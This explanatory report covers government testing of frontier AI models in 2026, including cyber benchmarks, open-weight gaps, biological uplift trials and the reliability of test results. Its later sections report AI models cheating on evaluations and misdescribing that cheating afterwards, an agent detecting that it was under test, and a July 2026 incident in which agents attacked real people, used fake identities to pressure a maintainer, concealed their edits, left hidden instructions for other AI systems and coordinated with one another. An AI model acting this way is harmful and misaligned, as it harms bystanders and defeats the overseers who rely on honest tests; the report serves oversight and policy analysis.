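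ExploitBench is also becoming too easy for the newest models. In July CAISI reported scores of 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5. By September OpenAI had reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new set from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized from its training data.

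UK AISI has also begun to test whether a model attacks systems when nobody has asked it to. A cyber range can't measure this, because the testers tell the model to attack. In simulations that the institute reported on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### How CAISI compares Chinese and American models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 1 May 2026, used nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To compare the model with 34 others over time, CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks using a version of *item response theory*, a technique from educational testing.

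The technique treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model completes the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. It puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800, Opus 4.6 about 999 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds of success were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would complete half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

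This method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests and estimate missing results. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32% on the 285 hacking challenges from a subset of them. The method's weakness is that it uses one number to represent quite different skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored at least 96% on all three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5, but its 32% on the hacking challenges was less than half of GPT-5.5's 71%.

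CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with others only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them use private tasks that are hard for a developer to train for. But hacking counted for only one-fifth of the total, so eight months is a poor guide to how soon an open-weight model will match a closed one at breaking into networks.

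### The open-weight gap

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking alone, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The table shows this estimate alongside CAISI's estimates and a newer British result.

| Open-weight model | What the institute compared | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
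|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI: five fields together | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI: short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI: all fields together | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI: cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI: short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI: ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
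| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | UK AISI: three new ranges | Mythos 5 | 4 months, or 5 until anyone could download it |

The two institutes agree closely about GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, when they test the same skill. The gap was wider on long attacks than on short tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the cyber frontier even then. UK AISI treats the results from ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long job.

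If the length of task models can complete still doubled every 4.7 months, a model four months behind the frontier could complete tasks a little over half as long as frontier models can, and a model seven months behind could complete tasks about a third as long.

Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can make 70 attempts with a weaker model for the price of one with a better model may prefer the weaker one, at least if failed attempts don't alert anybody.

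The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that same month. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It did not take full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

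Kimi K3 was well behind, but CAISI also reported a more worrying result. Kimi K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, had finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts by the summer. No model had been able to do this before April.

Its successor, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, narrowed the difference further. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges, which had stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. The institute concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while openly available models have become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the cyber tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that each successful attack cost about $42.

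Z.ai, another Chinese developer, is making progress similar to Moonshot's. In October Irregular reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

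### What this means for agreements with American companies

Access agreements and safeguards can limit who uses a closed American model, but they can't prevent others from getting a similarly skilled model for long. In June 2026 the Commerce Department considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for any foreigner to use without a licence. By November anyone could download a Chinese model that performed about as well on three of UK AISI's ranges.

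The agreements are still useful because they give governments warning. A test of a closed model today predicts fairly well what open models will be able to do in four to seven months. UK AISI measures that gap from the closed model's public release to the open model's, so an institute that gets access to a closed model two months before its release has two more months to alert defenders.

A policy that relies on this warning works only if somebody acts on it and the gap lasts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues in a joint report on Chinese models that much of their apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, American companies could widen the gap by making their models harder to copy, and their agreements with CAISI could sensibly cover this. If Chinese developers are mostly advancing through their own research, better protection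 would delay them less.

The committee also found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Businesses choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and the committee sees no competitive American alternative at that price. CAISI therefore needs to test these models whatever happens to its agreements, but without an agreement with the developer, it can only warn people.

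### What the tests have changed

The best-documented effect of these tests is official warnings to businesses. On the day UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. It is unclear how many will follow this advice, since many organisations have ignored similar advice for years.

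UK AISI also believes that the jump it observed in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings. The timing is consistent with this, since the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI could transform hacking and defence within months. But Anthropic had already announced in April how dangerous it thought Mythos Preview was, so the alliance might have issued its warning even without the institute's tests.

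The companies deserve most of the credit for giving defenders early access. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview, before UK AISI had published its results. OpenAI likewise relied on its own framework when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and strengthened its protections. The British tests gave outsiders a reason to believe the companies' claims about their models' abilities, but did not establish that the new protections work.

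The tests are harder to connect with government restrictions. A report from Amazon, rather than a score from an institute, apparently led to the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House wrote its executive order in the weeks after the Mythos results, and the order's threshold covers exactly the skill that had improved sharply, so the results may well have influenced it. Officials have not published enough of their reasoning to settle the question.

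Sceptics doubted that the spring results mattered much outside the laboratory. As Epoch AI describes their argument, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not cause a catastrophe. This counts against the more alarming predictions, but only two months had passed, and the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards that the testers had switched off.

In September software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In the same article Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. The developers of Linux, the widely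 used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement went further and predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The patches are a documented effect of AI on security, while the rise in incidents and the attacks on infrastructure were forecasts.

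Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, and mostly succeeded against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. These attacks needed far less skill than Zero Energy does, so UK AISI's tests of cheap open models are at least as relevant to them as its tests of frontier models.

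## What the biological and chemical tests measure and have found

Testers can safely let a model attack a simulated network, but they have no safe equivalent for biological and chemical weapons, since no institute can ask volunteers to build one. Evaluators therefore use *proxies*, which are safer tasks that require some of the same knowledge or skill. Much of the disagreement about this field is over how much evaluators can learn from these proxies.

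### From written questions to laboratory work

The easiest indirect test to run is a set of difficult questions. UK AISI wrote two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. It also gave the questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, whose scores are the baseline for judging models' answers.

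Troubleshooting questions are closer to daily laboratory work. They describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask what to do next. Some include a photograph and are worded vaguely, as a beginner might word them.

In planning tasks, the model writes full instructions for a procedure. UK AISI uses other AI models to score these plans out of ten, and a score below five means that the plan lacks something essential. Because the scoring is automated, the institute checked it by having some of the plans tried in a laboratory.

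Other tests give an AI agent practical work on a computer. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares agents with PhD biologists. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures but performed less consistently on tasks that required creativity.

All these tests measure the model alone. To find out whether it makes a person more capable, researchers need a controlled study in which they randomly choose who may use it.

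### How to calculate uplift

Uplift is usually a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the model / success rate without it

Suppose 80 people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf. Half may use the internet, and the other half may use the internet and a chatbot. A judge who doesn't know who baked which loaf accepts 12 of 40 from the first group and 18 of 40 from the second. There are three common ways to report this result:

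- *Ratio of success rates*: 45% / 30% = 1.5
- *Difference*: 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points
- *Ratio of odds* (successes divided by failures): (18/22) / (12/28) = 1.9

The odds ratio makes the chatbot look more useful than the other measures do, even though they all describe the same results. A ratio also doesn't show the starting rate, so a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both appear as a doubling.

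Even 80 bakers are too few to show whether the chatbot helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.5 runs from about 0.8 to 2.7, so the chatbot might have made no difference or done slight harm.

The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. A new model may be far more helpful than a search engine but no better than an older model that anyone can download. The second comparison matters more when deciding whether to release the new model.

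### Written tests: models ahead of experts

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report gives the most complete official results. It covers models released up to October 2025, so today's models are probably more capable than these results show.

| Test | Experts' score | Models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Passed the experts in early 2024; the best now score about 60% higher, or roughly 61% |
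| Chemistry questions | 48% | Catching up quickly with the results in biology |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Passed the experts in mid-2024; the best score almost 90% higher, or roughly 83% |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Passed the experts in mid-2025 |
| Writing laboratory plans | No score given | First feasible plans in late 2024 |

Models were weaker at one multi-step design task. They could find the right entries in scientific databases but struggled to put a complete design together.

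The institute also ran a study with non-experts. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan of those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a large effect, though the ratio of success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, the model group's success rate would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

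Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested 57 novices on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks. Novices who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were ignoring good answers or making them worse.

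### Novices in the laboratory

The largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a much less dramatic result. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts over eight weeks in summer 2025. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, helped pay for it.

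The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked on five tasks that together represented the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, but no instructions or teacher. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

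Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet but no AI (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign of uplift on its main measure, but it could not rule out a doubling of the completion rate. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

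The AI group did better on some other measures. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit is the most likely reading of the evidence.

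UK AISI's own laboratory studies sound more worrying. The Trends Report says that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates or figures for a comparison group. The link between use and success may also only show that persistent people ask more questions and finish more experiments. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

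### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Zhang and colleagues found about a fourfold uplift on written and computer-based tasks, while Hong and colleagues found about a 1.4-fold uplift in laboratory work. Both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain the gap. According to METR (2026), o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

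One reason is that specialists wrote those questions, including the relevant details and using the right terms. A beginner may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore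 up to 41%, about twice what the original analysis suggested.

This matters because bad advice is easier to fix than poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The 29 participants may have been more able than the rest, so others might not have done as well with a good plan. Still, the 2025 trial is not evidence about the models of late 2026. Repeating it with current models would be the most useful new study in this field.

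### Two British studies of biological tools

Chatbots are not the only AI systems that pose a biological risk, as scientists also use specialised AI tools that predict how proteins behave or design new ones. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, explains that researchers used to treat the two separately because chatbots might "raise the floor" by helping novices, while biological tools might "raise the ceiling" by helping experts. AI agents that write software blur that division, because they could help people modify biological tools or build their own.

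On 26 October 2026, UK AISI published two studies of ways to control these tools. One concerns filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Developers sometimes cite filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a widely used protein model trained with and without data on viruses. Filtering out that data made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other tasks. On one test, enlarging the filtered model improved its results on viral proteins only 36% as much as enlarging an unfiltered model did, but 99% as much on other proteins.

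But further training on the missing data restored the lost ability, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect much larger models better. Maiwald and colleagues also measured skill at prediction, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

Earlier work also found limits to data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that language models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A study by Scale AI and several partners found that biological models may retain knowledge that was filtered out of their training data, and that common techniques can recover it.

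The other October study deals with *managed access*, in which a developer keeps a tool on its own servers and checks who uses it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access controls to a tool's level of risk and verifying that users are legitimate. Managed access offers little protection if an outsider can rebuild the tool from a published description.

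*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four AI agents, built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. The agents had no internet access but received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper that described the original tool. The score was the new tool's performance on one measure, as a percentage of the original's.

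- *A commercial tool for designing molecules*, whose code is secret: all four agents averaged between 99% and 102%, even with only the abstract.
- *ProteinMPNN*, which proposes protein sequences to fit a given shape: with the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 110% and the others between 77% and 92%.
- *RFdiffusion3*, a more complex tool for designing proteins: no agent clearly succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known structures from a list instead of building the tool.

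The results are striking given that an average attempt cost between $13 and $31, but the agents reproduced single functions, not whole tools. The test for the commercial tool measured only whether the proposed molecules were chemically valid, which is an easy standard to meet. The agents may also have memorized ProteinMPNN during training, since 17 of the 24 attempts showed some sign of this. Their failure with RFdiffusion3 isn't very reassuring, because the tool's own training code also scored zero within the 12-hour limit.

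The two studies weaken the case for relying on filtering or secret code alone. Both suggest that control over data matters more, since the filtered models needed the missing data to recover and the agents got their data from the testers. But Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant protein data is already public. Restrictions could therefore protect new data much better than old data.

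The British government is also preparing in case controls fail. Two days before the studies came out, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to make the country more resilient to biological threats. The lab has up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments.

### What the American agencies do, and what the public sees

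For biological and chemical tests, CAISI can draw on other members of the TRAINS taskforce, such as the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a public example of what these partners can contribute, describes a pilot with ten employees of the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory. Some had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Ten people were too few for a statistically significant result. The pilot was more useful for showing where developers might place controls in the exchange between person and model, and the researchers want later studies to focus on how uplift happens.

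The public sees much less of this work than of the cyber tests. The joint tests of 2024 covered biology, but CAISI's best-known reports since then have dealt mainly with other subjects. Its draft guidance on measuring uplift describes some of the method but not the government's findings. UK AISI also gives much of its evidence to a small audience. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), its chemistry and biology team says it shares findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

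Detailed results could guide misuse here too, but the Trends Report shows that an institute can publish scores, expert baselines and confidence intervals without revealing the tasks.

### Hands-on skill and materials

Sceptics object that the proxies exaggerate the danger, because a person who can describe an experiment may still be unable to do it and would also need equipment and supplies that are hard to get. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. The low completion rates in the Active Site trial support the sceptics, at least for beginners with only eight weeks.

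In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial also gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher.

Researchers can test each barrier separately. Written tasks measure planning, and supervised trials with harmless materials measure manual skill. Investigators can also check whether suppliers refuse suspicious orders. The Active Site trial did not test this last barrier, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

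Small gains at several stages can also add up. If a project has four independent stages and a person has a 50% chance of passing each, the chance of finishing is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If a model raises each chance to 60%, the chance of finishing roughly doubles to 0.6⁴, or about 13%. But if one stage remains nearly impossible, the chance of finishing stays close to zero however much the model helps with the others. It is therefore worth finding out which stage stops most people and whether a new model helps with it.

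Trials with novices do not measure how much a model would help a trained biologist, who would not need help handling equipment but might gain more from advice on planning. Institutes should also run trials with experts, although experts are harder to recruit and the results would be more sensitive.

### What would justify restricting a release

A high score on written questions is not enough reason to stop a model. By late 2025, every frontier model that UK AISI tested was better than the experts at troubleshooting, so a rule based on that score would have stopped them all.

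A restriction would be easier to justify if people with the new model did substantially better than people with models already available to anyone, at a stage that normally stops them. Officials would also need to decide beforehand how much uplift is too much. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Without a threshold, officials could disagree about whether to treat a range of 0.74 to 2.62 as a lack of proof of danger or a lack of proof of safety.

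Requiring a laboratory trial for every model is impractical. Active Site's trial took eight weeks and the results came out six months later, whereas the American framework for cyber-capable models allows the government up to 30 days. Institutes could instead run a large trial every year or so, find out which quick tests best predict success in the laboratory, and use those tests on each new model.

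Testers would also have to show that the model is still dangerous with the developer's safeguards in place. In one UK AISI comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A developer that can improve its protections has a less drastic option than withholding the model. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

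The standard of proof for delaying a release should be lower for open-weight models, because they can't be recalled once released. If early evidence suggests a large uplift and a trial is under way, it is reasonable to ask the developer to wait for the result.

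## How far the test results can be trusted

A government that delays a model because of its test scores needs to know how accurate those scores are. Scores can be too low because the testers stopped a model before it finished, or too high because the model cheated. Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to ordinary use, since testers often switch off protections that customers can't. UK AISI has studied all these problems, and one of its tests went badly wrong in July 2026.

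### Bigger budgets, better scores

Testers usually cap the number of *tokens* an agent may use on a task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures how much computing it uses. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI researchers raised this cap step by step and recorded how the results changed.

| Test | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
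| UK AISI's short cyber tasks | 10 million or more | Models solved about 8% of tasks only at this level |
| The Last Ones (32-step attack) | 30 million or more | No model finished with less |
| Software engineering, public benchmarks | From 1 million to 10 million | Scores rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | From 1 million to 5 million | Scores rose by about 22% |
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | Above the usual budget | No improvement |
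| Cyber time horizon, one recent model | From 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
| Cyber time horizon, best models | From 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to about 14 hours |

Extra tokens let an agent work for longer or start again after a failure. This helps most when the agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether an attack succeeds. A model that answers a medical question gets no such feedback, which may be why its score stops rising.

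Longer tasks also need more tokens. UK AISI found that the number grows with the time *t* that a skilled person would take:

tokens ∝ t^a, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore stops agents first on the longest tasks, which matter most for judging how much of an attack a model could carry out alone. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success shows a model can do at least that much. An agent that fails may only have run out of tokens.

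The cap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the trend with a 4.7-month doubling time became 60% steeper, time horizons would double about every 2.9 months (4.7 / 1.6) and grow about 17-fold a year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, since the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

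The 14-hour figure needs some caution because the longest task in UK AISI's suite takes a person only 12 hours. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, and a single time horizon doesn't show this. But capped cyber tests have clearly understated what the best models can do.

UK AISI now tests models at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is trying to find the smallest budget that still gives an informative result. Other evaluators have the same problem. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* because many evaluations still report results at a single low budget.

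The obstacle is the amount of computation required. One evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* makes five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, or nearly 27 billion tokens if every attempt uses its full budget. The study found that 20 runs of at most a million tokens were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. But governments most want to know which new tasks a new model will solve, and this remained hard to predict.

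The budget should depend on which attackers a government is worried about. A long run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so a criminal gang could afford many, and a hostile state far more. METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a raw score is fine if more spending barely changes it, but that the measure should take spending into account if the score rises steeply with it.

No budget is large enough if a model underperforms on purpose. The AI Security Institute compared ten ways of detecting this in December 2025.

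### Cheating

On 21 July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

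UK AISI ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives a rate of 7.8%, or about 37 runs, for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not cheat more often, and UK AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how a developer trains its models.

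To find the cheating, the institute had another language model read the full record of each run and mark suspicious actions. Staff refined this monitor to reduce false alarms, then used cases they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The monitor may still miss some cheating, so the published rates are minimums.

Simpler methods worked badly. When staff asked the models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

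Attempts to cheat don't necessarily inflate the published scores. UK AISI's staff check transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish, and as far as they know, no model has cheated successfully in those results, though they may have missed some cheating. Had GPT-5.4's detected attempts been counted, they would have raised its success rate by at most 14 percentage points, and probably by much less, since some attempts fail. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

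CAISI has found agents cheating too, and NIST describes a tool the centre built to search its old transcripts for more cases. These checks take time, which testers often lack before a launch.

### Tests without safeguards

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the Zero Energy tests, which were run with the safeguards off. A score from such a test measures what a model can do, but not how often harm will follow. To estimate that, officials would also need to know how many people want to attack, how many of them can get past the safeguards, and how well the targets defend themselves. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of runs with its filters off, but only one would-be attacker in 50 can get past the filters. If real targets were as weak as the test network, 1.6% of would-be attackers would succeed. A better filter would lower that figure without changing the model's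 score, while people who stole the model's weights could succeed 80% of the time.

Tests also have artificial time limits. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use by staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and authorising them repeatedly.

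A model may also work out that it is in a test. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on an agent it had placed in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### The incident of July 2026

Later that summer, agents in one of the institute's tests attacked people unconnected to the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. They ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. The agents worked in isolated virtual machines, but they had open access to the internet, and staff had disabled the developers' cyber filters.

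In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one long line of activity. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

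The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. UK AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented worse outcomes.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran, so the institute did not respond until three days later. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

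Several mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Staff had given agents internet access to download tools, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. They also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because they assumed the models' training made this unnecessary.

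### What the rates can and can't show

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions. The table gives the rates, with 95% confidence intervals that assume the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
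| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | Under 1% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The intervals are wide, and would be wider for each of the other five models. If those models shared the 44 runs about equally, each had roughly nine. A model that misbehaves in a third of its runs would have about a 1 in 40 chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately exposed its own login details for other agents to find. Later agents found and used such material, so some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

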